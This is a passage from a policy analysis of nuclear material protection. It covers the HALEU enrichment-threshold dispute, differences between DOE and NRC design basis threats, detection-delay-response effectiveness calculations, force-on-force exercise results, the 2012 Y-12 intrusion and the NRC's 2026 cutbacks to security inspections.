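| 100 kg | 20% | 20 kg | I | Defeat the theft threat |

Any system of categories will have materials just on either side of a line, but a sharp line has advantages. Operators know in advance which rules they must follow. They also have a good reason to keep their uranium enriched below 20%, where it is less useful to a bomb-maker.

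More oddly, no quantity of uranium at 19.75% enrichment reaches Category I. A tonne of it contains almost forty times as much uranium-235 as the 25 kg in the table, but the rules don't specify any thieves that a plant holding the tonne must defeat. Category II also includes small amounts of highly enriched uranium. According to an NRC page on fuel facilities, the same section 73.67 governs a licensee with slightly more than 1 kg of uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or above. Treating these licensees alike makes sense only if uranium just below 20% is of little use in a weapon, however much of it a thief has.

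### The dispute over fuel just below 20%

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Science*. They examined high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which they define as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Many designers of new reactors want to use it, most of them at 19.75%. Some designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

Kemp and colleagues argued that HALEU could be used directly in a weapon and that a single reactor might contain enough for one. They asked Congress to have the US weapons laboratories review the question and an independent body check the result. Based on the information already public, they favoured limiting power reactor fuel to below 10–12% enrichment. If reactors kept using more highly enriched fuel, Kemp and colleagues wanted sufficiently large quantities of it to be classed as Category I.

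Kemp and colleagues also looked at where the 20% line came from. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work the NRC later took over, thought that enough uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could matter for weapons, so it allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20% only in limited quantities. The later domestic rules exempted any quantity below 20%, and the NRC adopted the 20% line in 1979. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators weren't worried because each research reactor held so little HALEU and it seemed implausible that thieves would rob several at once.

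If this history is right, the category table contains an old assumption about the threat, that nobody will rob several reactors at once, even though it appears only as an enrichment figure. That assumption no longer helps when one site holds as much material as many research reactors.

A later paper, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025), proposed that HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 get protection similar to that of Category I material. This threshold is four times the one for highly enriched uranium because HALEU is harder to use. The 100 kg in the example contains 19.75 kg of uranium-235, which would put it right at the threshold, while the tonne would be far above it.

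The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the *Science* article in an open letter. It said that making a working weapon from HALEU would pose highly complex problems, and would be impossible with certain types of fuel. It added that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert or misuse it. The society thought the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own, because countries had agreed the existing definitions through the IAEA. It also objected that Kemp and colleagues had asked for a review while already recommending what it should conclude.

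The last two objections have some force. If the United States alone moved the line, the same fuel would be in Category I at an American plant and Category II elsewhere. A review is also less convincing when its sponsors have already named the answer, although Kemp and colleagues did ask for independent checking. The record of research reactors is weaker evidence than it looks, because those reactors held small amounts and a thief who passed up a few kilograms might have been more interested in several hundred.

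The public can't settle the technical question because the best evidence is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, joined the exchange in January 2025, when its administrator, Jill Hruby, wrote that enrichment, quantity, fuel form and reactor type all matter in judging the risk. According to NNSA (2025), the agency's laboratories had evaluated HALEU regularly, most of their reports were classified, and the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies.

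The NRC has options between the present list and the full theft threat. It can require extra measures for a particular Category II site, and Kemp and colleagues quote a 2023 statement in which it said that HALEU might need them. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed broader changes to its physical security rules. Another option would be a representative threat statement, so that the people who write the list would at least know which thieves the watchman and the alarm are meant to deal with.

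### The same material with different attackers

The HALEU dispute is about whether to change the category. In 2007, GAO examined two federal agencies that had material in the same category but required protection against different attackers.

The Department of Energy is responsible for Category I material at government sites, which contractors operate. The NRC regulates commercial licensees with Category I material, who work mainly under contract to the Department. So similar weapons-grade material can fall under either agency's rules, depending on who owns the facility.

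The two agencies had once tried to keep their requirements comparable, and in 2000 the NRC imposed extra requirements on its licensees for that reason. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, both agencies adopted more demanding design basis threats, the NRC in 2003 and the Department most recently in 2005, but the two threats were no longer alike. GAO's public summary doesn't give the details, which are classified.

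GAO found several reasons for the difference. The Department had relied on the *Postulated Threat*, a 2003 document on likely attackers of American nuclear weapon facilities and similar sites. The NRC had helped the Defense Intelligence Agency produce it, but didn't think it applied to commercial facilities. The NRC also limited its design basis threat to attackers it thought a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and left stronger ones to the government. The Department and the NRC had also stopped fully sharing classified information about how someone might misuse the material.

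The first of these reasons is a disagreement about evidence, the second is a decision about who should be responsible, and the third is a failure to cooperate, so none of them comes from the material itself.

In 2007 the NRC's licensees didn't have the same legal authority as the Department's sites to acquire heavier weapons, such as fully automatic ones, or to use deadly force to protect the material. GAO recommended giving them that authority and setting a single design basis threat for all sites that store or process Category I material.

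Both agencies rejected the single threat. In his October 2007 letter, NRC chairman Dale Klein argued that a common threat would oversimplify the differences between sites, the quantities they held, and the many forms of Category I material, which vary in risk and in how attractive they are to an attacker. He added that the *Postulated Threat* was a Defense Department product that didn't represent the intelligence community as a whole, and that the document warned against using it as the only reason to change a security programme.

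Klein's point about the *Postulated Threat* is fair, because one document shouldn't decide the matter. His main argument is weaker, because if some forms of Category I material are much easier to use in a bomb than others, the agencies could divide the category into finer grades and set a threat for each. The same form of material would still get the same protection under either agency. Differences between sites are a good reason for different walls, sensors and guard posts, but these can all be designed to stop the same team of attackers.

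The NRC's view of what private guards can do was a better argument. In the same letter, it described its design basis threats as the largest threats that private facilities must be able to defeat. This could justify requiring less of the operator, but not protecting the material less, because the government would then have to provide whatever protection the operator doesn't.

### The Department of Energy changes its mind

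The Department's own requirements also changed several times while its material stayed in the same category. It adopted a new design basis threat in 2003. The next year, GAO's *Nuclear Security* report on the Department recommended a funded plan for meeting the new requirements across all its sites, which would also cover closing facilities and transporting material.

The Department then adopted a much more demanding threat in 2004. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the Secretary of Energy lowered the requirements on 30 November 2005 to something closer to those of 2003. The site that holds assembled warheads and the office that transports them still had to meet the tougher version. POGO blames the reduction on the cost of meeting the higher standard.

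POGO is a critic of the Department, and it doesn't show that cost was the only reason. But a change in the material can't explain the decision, because plutonium at one of the other sites was as useful to a thief in December 2005 as it had been in October. The exceptions do match a difference in consequences, since a thief who stole a warhead wouldn't have to build a bomb. The Department seems to have used the threat partly as a substitute for finer categories, by requiring only the targets whose loss would be worst to withstand the strongest attackers.

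The Department could also reduce the cost by keeping its material in fewer places, so that it had fewer sites to defend against a strong team. When GAO published *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), the Department had special nuclear material at ten sites in eight states and planned to consolidate it to save money on security. It had set up a committee for this in 2005, but GAO found little progress.

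POGO says that people inside the Department had already suggested consolidation as an alternative to lower requirements, and that the Department ignored them. Both options save money, but lowering the design basis threat means accepting that a stronger team might succeed at any of the sites, whereas closing a site leaves that team with one fewer target. However, consolidation takes years and requires the Department to ship the material, which is itself risky, while a Secretary can lower the design basis threat in a day.

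### Should the same material have the same minimum threat everywhere?

Countries have largely agreed on the categories but not on the attackers. Three kilograms of plutonium are in Category I under the IAEA's recommendations wherever they are, but each state decides for itself who might try to steal them. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard University, is among those who have argued that every site with weapons-usable material, in any country, should be able to defeat a minimum set of attackers. GAO made a domestic version of this argument about the two American agencies when it held that the protection of Category I material should not differ by location.

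The case for a minimum depends on two facts about theft. First, a thief can take plutonium from one country and use it in another, so a government that saves money on guards puts foreigners at risk as well as its own citizens. Second, thieves can choose their target. If nine sites can defeat a large team and a tenth can defeat only a small one, a medium-sized team will prefer the tenth, and better guards at the other nine won't stop it.

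Attackers' ability to choose their target also weakens a common argument for low security requirements, that a country has no armed groups of its own. A national threat assessment that looks mostly at domestic groups will miss a foreign group that would cross the border because the country's facilities are weakly guarded.

Opponents of a common standard can reply that attackers are not equally likely everywhere. A country at war with an insurgent movement has to expect larger and better-armed teams than a peaceful island does. Armed groups can't move people, weapons and explosives across every border with equal ease, and they may not know which site is the weakest. If the island had to prepare for such teams, it would use money that might be better spent elsewhere, perhaps on detecting employees who steal. States also differ in whether private guards may legally carry heavy weapons and in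 how quickly soldiers or police can arrive.

These are good reasons not to give every site the same threat, but a minimum would still let threats differ. The country with the insurgency could add attackers to the minimum. The island could meet part of the requirement with police or soldiers, and a site with no water nearby wouldn't need to spend anything on defending against boats. The proposal would only prevent a local assessment from concluding that a site with enough plutonium for a bomb doesn't need to be able to stop even a modest armed team or a lone employee.

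The insider is the easiest part of the minimum to justify. An armed group might be unable to reach the island, but the plant there has employees with access to the plutonium. No state can be confident that none of them will ever steal it or help someone else steal it.

The case for a common threat is much weaker for sabotage. A release of radiation does most of its harm near the plant, although it can cross borders, and a saboteur can't direct it at a city of his choice. The harm also depends on the design of the building and its cooling. Local conditions therefore deserve more weight, and a common threat would be harder to justify for two reactors that could release different amounts.

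A minimum for theft has problems of its own. States would have to agree on it, and the level acceptable to all of them might be low. Governments that now do more could treat it as sufficient and cut back. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because states keep the numbers of attackers and the weapons in their design basis threats secret. A general description like the one in section 73.1 could be public without helping attackers much, but the two American threats show that such a description reveals little about the attackers' strength. Two countries could adopt the same sentence about a well-trained team with automatic weapons and assume very different numbers of attackers.

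The American case suggests that international agreement would be hard. The Department of Energy and the NRC belong to the same government, have access to much of the same intelligence and look after similar material. They could also compare their secret numbers, which two foreign governments usually can't, yet they still declined to adopt a common threat. An international minimum would probably have to start with the general attributes and the insider, and leave the numbers to each state, perhaps with confidential reviews by other countries.

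## How does a facility show that it could defeat the specified attacker?

An operator can calculate the chance that its alarms, barriers and guards would stop the attackers in the design basis threat, and it can stage mock attacks to test those defenses.

### Detection, delay and response

Protection against an armed team has three parts. Detection means that a sensor picks up the intruders and someone confirms that the alarm is real. Delay means that walls, doors and distance slow the intruders down. Response means that enough armed guards reach the right place to stop them.

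Guards can't respond until they know about an attack, so delaying the attackers before the first alarm doesn't help. A thick wall is no use if intruders can spend all night cutting through it unnoticed. A sensor is useful only if, when it triggers the alarm, the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to respond. If the attackers need two more minutes and the guards need five, the alarm comes too late.

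The standard calculation multiplies two probabilities:

effectiveness = probability of interrupting the attack × probability of then defeating the attackers

The guards interrupt the attack if they arrive before the attackers finish. If the sensors work independently, the probability of interruption is one minus the probability that every sensor that could alert the guards in time misses the attackers.

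Suppose the invented plant with 3 kg of plutonium powder has three sensors, and its guards need five minutes to respond. An armed team takes four minutes to get from the fence into the building, five minutes to open the vault with power tools, and two minutes to collect the powder and leave. A team with explosives opens the vault in one minute.

| Sensor | Chance of detecting the team | Time left, with power tools | Time left, with explosives |
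|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Building entrance | 0.8 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Vault | 0.9 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Against the team with power tools, only the first two sensors are timely, so the vault sensor adds nothing even though it is the best of the three. The first two both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the guards interrupt the attack with probability 0.90. If they then have a 0.8 chance of winning, effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72.

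If the attackers use explosives, the entrance sensor also detects them too late for the guards to interrupt them, which leaves only the fence and a 0.5 chance of interruption. If this team also has better weapons and the guards win only half the time, effectiveness falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the plutonium, its category and the building are unchanged.

The operator could fit a vault door that takes five minutes to breach with explosives. That would make the entrance sensor timely again and raise effectiveness to 0.45. Better weapons and training for the guards could restore their 0.8 chance of winning, but effectiveness would reach only 0.40 without the new door. The plant needs both improvements to get back to 0.72.

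For sabotage, the calculation counts time only until the attackers have done the damage. The operator also has to repeat the calculation for every plausible route, because attackers who study the site will choose the weakest one.

### What the calculation handles badly

Testers can measure how often a sensor detects someone climbing a fence and how long people take to cut through a door, but the chance of winning a gunfight against attackers who are willing to die can only be estimated from simulations, exercises and judgement. A result such as 0.72 therefore looks more exact than it is, and the regulator still has to decide whether it is good enough.

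A more serious problem is that failures often share a cause. The example assumes that the fence sensor and the entrance sensor fail independently, but both may depend on the same power supply or the same tired operator. If there is a 20% chance that one fault makes both useless, the probability of interruption against the first team falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and effectiveness falls from 0.72 to about 0.58. A third sensor on the same power supply would help little.

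An insider can cause such a fault on purpose. An employee helping the armed attackers could tell them which camera is broken, leave the vault open and send the guards to the wrong building, weakening detection, delay and response all at once. Using the ordinary probabilities for that attack would make the plant look far safer than it is.

The calculation fits an insider acting alone even less well. The employee who carries out 30 g of powder at a time never breaks in, so there is no race against the guards. An employee who has found a way to hide the powder from a detector at the exit once can probably use it a hundred times, so the chances of being caught on each trip aren't independent. If they were independent, and each were 5%, the detector would be more than 99% likely to catch the employee within a hundred trips. Even then, it would take about twenty trips on average, and more than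 500 g would already be gone.

### How a force-on-force exercise works

In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat against a site's guards. Since 2005, American law has required the NRC to hold these exercises at least once every three years at the facilities it selects, which are nuclear power plants and Category I fuel facilities. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC must limit any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

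Until the end of 2025, inspectors spent a week at the site studying its defences and running through attacks on a model of it. They then wrote the attack scenarios with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The operator had two weeks to object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat, while the mock attackers planned and rehearsed. The mock attackers usually carried out two attacks during a second week on site.

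At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach a complete target set and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. At a Category I facility, the exercises also cover theft. The weapons fire blanks and carry lasers that register hits, and the explosives are simulated. A second set of guards stays out of the exercise to protect the site from real attackers.

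The guards know roughly when to expect the mock attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*, the NRC contacted a plant about six weeks ahead to arrange the date. The plant needs some warning to find two sets of guards and to make sure nobody shoots a mock attacker by mistake. But the warning makes an exercise a better test of how guards fight than of whether they would notice intruders on an ordinary night.

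Two exercises are also a small sample. If each were an independent test, a site with an effectiveness of 0.72 would win both about half the time, and a site at 0.25 would win both about one time in sixteen. Two wins are therefore fairly good evidence that a defence isn't hopeless, but a regulator can't learn much from them about whether it is good or excellent.

### Who plays the attacker?

The nuclear industry supplies the mock attackers for the NRC's exercises at power plants. In a background paper for its 2026 reforms, the NRC described two teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In 2019 the commission allowed operators to propose more teams.

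This creates a conflict of interest, since the organisations that manage the attackers represent or own the plants whose reputations would suffer if the attackers won. A team could lose on purpose, but a subtler danger is that it might attack with less imagination than a real enemy, and an observer could easily credit the plant's defences when a weak attack fails.

The NRC has tried to limit the problem by keeping the mock attackers independent of the site, providing the laser equipment and writing the scenarios itself. Its inspectors and the military advisers also supervise the team. These precautions make it hard to rig the plan, but they do less to stop the mock attackers from holding back during the exercise.

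### The tests of the 1990s

The NRC ran its first programme of mock attacks, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations, from 1991 to 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations, which covered 68 sites, 12 of them twice. Each evaluation could include several exercises. In the table, an evaluation is a failure if the attackers won at least one exercise.

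| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened or specially trained for the test | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As described in the security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Total | 80 | 29 | 36% |

The true gap may have been larger. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plant's plan required, on average 80% more, although the reports often didn't mention them. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations used only the planned number of guards, so at least seven of the 35 in the second row belong in the first. Plants could also stop using the extra guards after the evaluation, because the NRC could only enforce the plan.

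The attackers were weaker than they should have been. They were managers, off-duty guards and guards from other plants. They had no training in terrorist tactics, and some had a stake in the defenders' success. Most carried rubber guns, so judges had to decide who had been hit. The evaluations never included everything in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have produced so many failures that the programme might have been shut down.

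The NRC briefly cancelled the programme in 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* reported that some in the industry had complained about the cost, while others said the tests had improved their security. David Orrik, who directed the programme, told the newspaper that at one reactor the mock attackers had simulated enough damage to cause a core melt.

Orrik and three colleagues filed a formal objection. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* agreed with much of their diagnosis. It found that most plants complied with their approved security plans but couldn't necessarily show that they could defeat the design basis threat. NRC inspectors checked compliance with the plan, and a plan could meet every technical requirement without stopping the attackers. But the panel recommended suspending the tests until the NRC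 had resolved this problem, because the improvements plants made to pass them might amount to new requirements that the agency had never formally justified.

In November 1998 the NRC's chairman reinstated the programme, starting with the 11 sites that hadn't yet been evaluated (NRC press release, 1998). She had good reason to, because if the NRC had waited for better rules before testing, it would have lost its best evidence of what was wrong with the old ones.

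### Recent results

The NRC suspended the exercises after September 11, 2001 and introduced a redesigned programme in November 2004. The results have been much better since. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these figures for 2025, when the agency carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a Category I fuel facility:

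| Outcome | Meaning at a power plant | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of it | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise and hid the result | 0 |

Bad weather and a government shutdown led the NRC to cancel three more exercises. From 2018 to 2025, it recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year and none in 2020 or 2024. It rated all eight at the lowest of its four levels of significance, even though an ineffective exercise at a power plant means the guards failed to prevent simulated damage to the reactor core or spent fuel.

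Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the NRC for decades, accepts that plants have improved significantly. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants each year. This is reasonable as a rough average, since one failure in 18 inspections is about 6%, but it can't be right for the two years without a failure.

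He writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, which is harder to reconcile with GAO's count of 29 failures in all 80 evaluations. That would leave only two failures in the last 23, so the two counts probably use different definitions of failure. Both still show a much worse record than today's, even though the attackers then were less well trained and equipped.

The exercises still reveal problems that inspectors can't see in a security plan. The NRC's background paper gives the example of guards who risked shooting one another because of how they moved and identified targets.

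A good result in an exercise is weak evidence of good computer security. In 2025, 41 of the 61 inspection findings at power plants concerned cybersecurity, and five came from force-on-force inspections. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants' programmes mature.

### The intrusion at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the Department of Energy stores highly enriched uranium. One was an 82-year-old nun, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*. They cut through three fences, reached the uranium storage building, defaced its exterior and hit the wall with a hammer. They had no automatic weapons or explosives, so they were far weaker than any team the site was supposed to defeat.

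The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures in every part of the defence:

- **Detection:** The alarms went off, but a fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. An officer looked with another camera, which showed the intruders, and didn't notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
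- **Delay:** The builders had left out an extra barrier like those elsewhere on the site. One official said that the building's own security features made it unnecessary, but others said that the reason was money.
- **Response:** No guard went promptly to investigate. The first to arrive stayed in his vehicle on the phone until the protesters walked up and surrendered, and he then let them wander about and take things from their bags.

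These failures were linked. After frequent false alarms, the guards expected another one, and the broken camera made it harder to see that this one was real. When equipment broke, managers relied on sending an officer to look, which depended on the guards taking alarms seriously. If guards act on only one alarm in five, a sensor that detects 95% of intruders gives a 19% chance that they will respond to an intruder.

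Senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the better sites of its kind, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the faults.

The DOE Office of Inspector General also blamed the way the site was organised. One contractor looked after the alarms and cameras while another supplied the guards. Federal officials rated the site using reports based on the contractors' own assessments, and some believed they couldn't order repairs as long as a contractor had a substitute measure in place. After the break-in, the site repaired the camera, reduced false alarms and began adding barriers, and the two contracts came under one manager.

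The incident shows that a site with plenty of sensors, guards and money can still fail at the first step, when someone has to take an alarm seriously. It doesn't show that thieves could have taken the uranium, since the protesters didn't get into the building. It also doesn't show how the guards would have fought an armed team.

The Department inspected the site the next month. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, the day before guards were due to take a knowledge test, an inspector found a copy of it in a patrol vehicle, and the inspectors had to rewrite it. Many of the guards and their supervisors had received the questions and answers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that the Inspector General found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted the credibility of contractors who testified that nobody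 had intended to cheat.

### Inspections at half the cost

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to cut back security inspections at power plants. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (NRC, 2026) says the new programme will take about half the resources of the old one. The agency's staff had estimated that their version would reduce inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

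The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum that records the decision, replaces eight of the eleven existing inspection procedures with two new ones. Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, and inspectors will check nuclear material accounting only when needed. Operators can help write the scenarios for mock attacks, and the NRC will describe the results as lessons.

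In a bigger change, the NRC will stop running mock attacks at power plants after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, and will instead watch one that the operator runs. Its proposed security rules of June 2026 also deal with how often plants must hold drills.

The NRC gives several reasons. It says that 25 years of experience have shown it which inspections matter, and that inspectors should assess a plant's overall performance instead of checking separate requirements one by one. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order of May 2025 also told it to work more efficiently and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) adds that labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective" encouraged operators to treat them as contests and argue over the scenarios.

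This view has some merit. An operator that fears a bad mark has a reason to prepare for the exercise instead of for an attack, as many did in the 1990s. Pauses and simulations can also distort a result, and a plant's staff may learn more from an exercise if they can admit what went wrong.

But the staff wanted the NRC to keep running the exercises. They proposed two at each inspection, because a single one might end quickly or test only one kind of attack. The commissioners kept the number at one. The staff also warned that the new programme might miss breaches in lower-risk areas, find cybersecurity problems later and raise doubts about the NRC's independence.

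Lyman gave a harsher reply in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), comparing exercises run by the operators to professional wrestling and saying that the conflict of interest would violate the law. He also objects that some inspections will pass to the inspectors based at each plant, who are overworked and lack specialised security training. The staff had said that these inspectors would need only limited training. Lyman traces the idea of self-run exercises to an industry proposal from before September 2001, and the Nuclear Energy Institute asked again in July 2025 for an end to NRC-led exercises.

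The legal dispute is about what it means for the NRC to "conduct" an evaluation that includes a mock attack. The agency might argue that watching and assessing an operator's exercise is enough, but it would still have to deal with the conflict of interest. That looks difficult, because the three protections listed in its own background paper (an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC) don't apply to the operator-run exercises that the agency already observes. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028, which could include replacements for these protections.

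The industry already supplies the attackers, so the change is smaller than it would be if government soldiers played them. Operators also have a strong interest in preventing a real attack. But self-assessment has a poor record of finding problems. GAO found that NRC inspectors recorded 72 security violations at power plants in 2000 and 2001, including a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour. The plants reported no problems in their own quarterly assessments from 2001 through the first half of 2003, though they had to include only the most serious ones.

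The staff also plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can include, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. They say this will prevent unrealistically complicated attacks. A limit can be sensible, since real attackers rarely combine every possible strength, and the Department of Energy has a similar system. But if scenarios always leave out the same features, a plant could pass every exercise without facing part of the threat it is supposed to defeat.

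The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. A decline will be harder to notice once the NRC stops classifying exercises as effective or ineffective, because the annual report to Congress will no longer include a count of failures. Inspection findings are a poor substitute for that count. They fell by 48% in 2025, but the NRC also made fewer inspections that year and told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items, so the fall doesn't show that security improved.

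## How has the NRC revised its design basis threats since 2001?

The NRC adopted its first design basis threats in 1979. The published text described saboteurs as "several persons" and thieves as a "small group", possibly with help from one insider. In 1994, the year after terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a van bomb, the NRC added a bomb carried in a four-wheel-drive vehicle. The public description had not changed again by September 11, 2001.

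### The orders of 2002 and 2003

The NRC first responded to the attacks by issuing orders. An order binds the licensees it names and can take effect immediately, while a new regulation normally has to go through public comment.

Part of the February 2002 order applied regardless of who the attackers were. It required power plants to plan how they would use equipment they already had or could easily get to cool the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel pool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant. The NRC found in its 2002 and 2003 inspections that plants' strategies differed significantly, so it issued more guidance, inspected every plant in 2005 and ordered further measures in June 2006. The 2002 order also required operators to look for weaknesses in their computer systems.

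On 29 April 2003 the NRC ordered power reactors and Category I fuel facilities to defend against stronger attackers. It had first reviewed intelligence on what likely attackers could do and asked government agencies and the industry for comments. Operators had to rewrite their security, guard training and contingency plans. According to the NRC, the improvements included more guards, patrols, posts and barriers; vehicle checks farther from the plant; stricter screening of employees; and closer coordination with police and the armed forces.

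The public could therefore read about the new defences but not about the attackers they were meant to stop. GAO later disclosed that the revised threat included more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb, but the exact figures stayed secret. For almost four years, the regulation kept its old wording and described weaker attackers than the ones plants had to defeat.

### Did the industry weaken the 2003 threat?

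In its March 2006 report *Nuclear Power Plants*, GAO found that the NRC's process for setting the 2003 threat was generally logical and well defined. The NRC's threat assessment staff had based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do, and the number of attackers in the final version was generally in line with what they first recommended.

The NRC staff sent their draft of the revised threat to interested parties, including the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the changes, such as the inclusion of certain weapons. The staff then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of the intelligence had prompted these changes. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process had created the appearance that the NRC was choosing attackers the industry thought it reasonable and feasible to defend against,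 instead of assessing the threat itself.

The order of events fits both explanations. Industry experts may have pointed out that a weapon was less useful against a reactor than the staff had assumed, which would be a good reason to reexamine the intelligence. Or they may have objected because defending against the weapon would be expensive. The drafts are classified, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

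GAO recommended that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's comments. This separation would help because the threat assessment would be finished before anyone discussed what was affordable. GAO also recommended explicit criteria for the commissioners' decisions on changes to the design basis threat.

### The twelve factors

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise its design basis threats by regulation and to consider twelve factors, but didn't require it to include any of them in the threats. The table lists the factors and what the NRC did about each in its final rule of March 2007.

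| Factor | The NRC's response in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Added attackers who are willing to kill or die and who can attack in several groups |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added a cyber attack and kept incapacitating agents |
| Several coordinated teams with many people | Added several ways of grouping the attackers but kept their number secret |
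| Help from several employees | Removed the wording that limited inside help to one person |
| Suicide attacks | Wrote into the rule a level of commitment it said it had always assumed |
| Attacks by water and air | Added boats and a waterborne bomb; left defence against aircraft to the government |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons but kept the size of the bombs secret |
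| Detailed knowledge of the facility | Added enough knowledge to find the right equipment or location |
| Long-lasting fires | Made no change, because a fire is a result of an attack and not a feature of the attacker |
| Attacks on spent fuel shipments | Relied on a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| Emergency planning | Dealt with it outside the rule |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate theft threat, with details that differ in secret |

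The NRC received 919 comments on its draft, about 820 of them in favor of steel shields or similar barriers against aircraft, which a 2004 petition had proposed. Other commenters objected that plants wouldn't have to defend against 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC replied that one official report had described the attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had treated them as a single act by four teams. If the hijackings are counted separately, the largest team had five members.

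The NRC considered both readings in a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. It also studied attacks on guarded facilities and terrorists' own training manuals. This was important because most terrorists attack places with little protection, where a few people are enough, and a team that planned to fight its way into a nuclear plant would probably be larger than average. But there have been too few attacks on guarded sites to determine how many attackers to expect. The NRC also didn't disclose how it turned a range of group sizes into a single number, which would differ greatly depending on whether it was based on the typical attack or one of the largest.

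The NRC told commenters that it doesn't intend the design basis threat to be a worst case. Its staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. That is somewhat narrower than the IAEA's later advice, which also covers abilities that attackers haven't demonstrated.

The NRC's answer on theft included the case of a power plant it had allowed to test four fuel assemblies made of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. The assemblies technically brought the plant into Category I, but the agency exempted it from several of the theft requirements. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6% plutonium, so a thief would have needed a lot of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough for a weapon. The NRC judged the material by how useful it would be to a thief in that form, rather than by its category alone.

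### What the 2007 rule changed

The final rule took effect in April 2007. Existing licensees had little to do, because the 2003 orders already required most of what it contained. The rule applied similar requirements to whole classes of facility, including any that the NRC might license later.

Several of the important changes were deletions. The old text gave the attackers weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones, which made those the limit. The new text says only "including", so hand-held automatic weapons are now an example and the NRC can add heavier ones. The NRC also removed "several persons" and "small group" because it found them too subjective, and removed "individual" from the description of inside help.

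These deletions made the threat more flexible and the public text less informative. The old rule described several saboteurs and perhaps one insider. The new rule describes the attackers at greater length but gives no indication of their number, which now appears only in the secret adversary characteristics documents.

Public commenters exposed a loophole in the staff's draft. The vote record, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), contains pages from that draft, in which the attackers could operate "as one or more teams". The commenters pointed out that an operator might read "or" as a choice and prepare for only one team. The staff's draft reply denied that the phrase was ambiguous, but the final rule lists each way the attackers might group themselves. The NRC explained that a plan able to stop only one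 of these groupings would fail.

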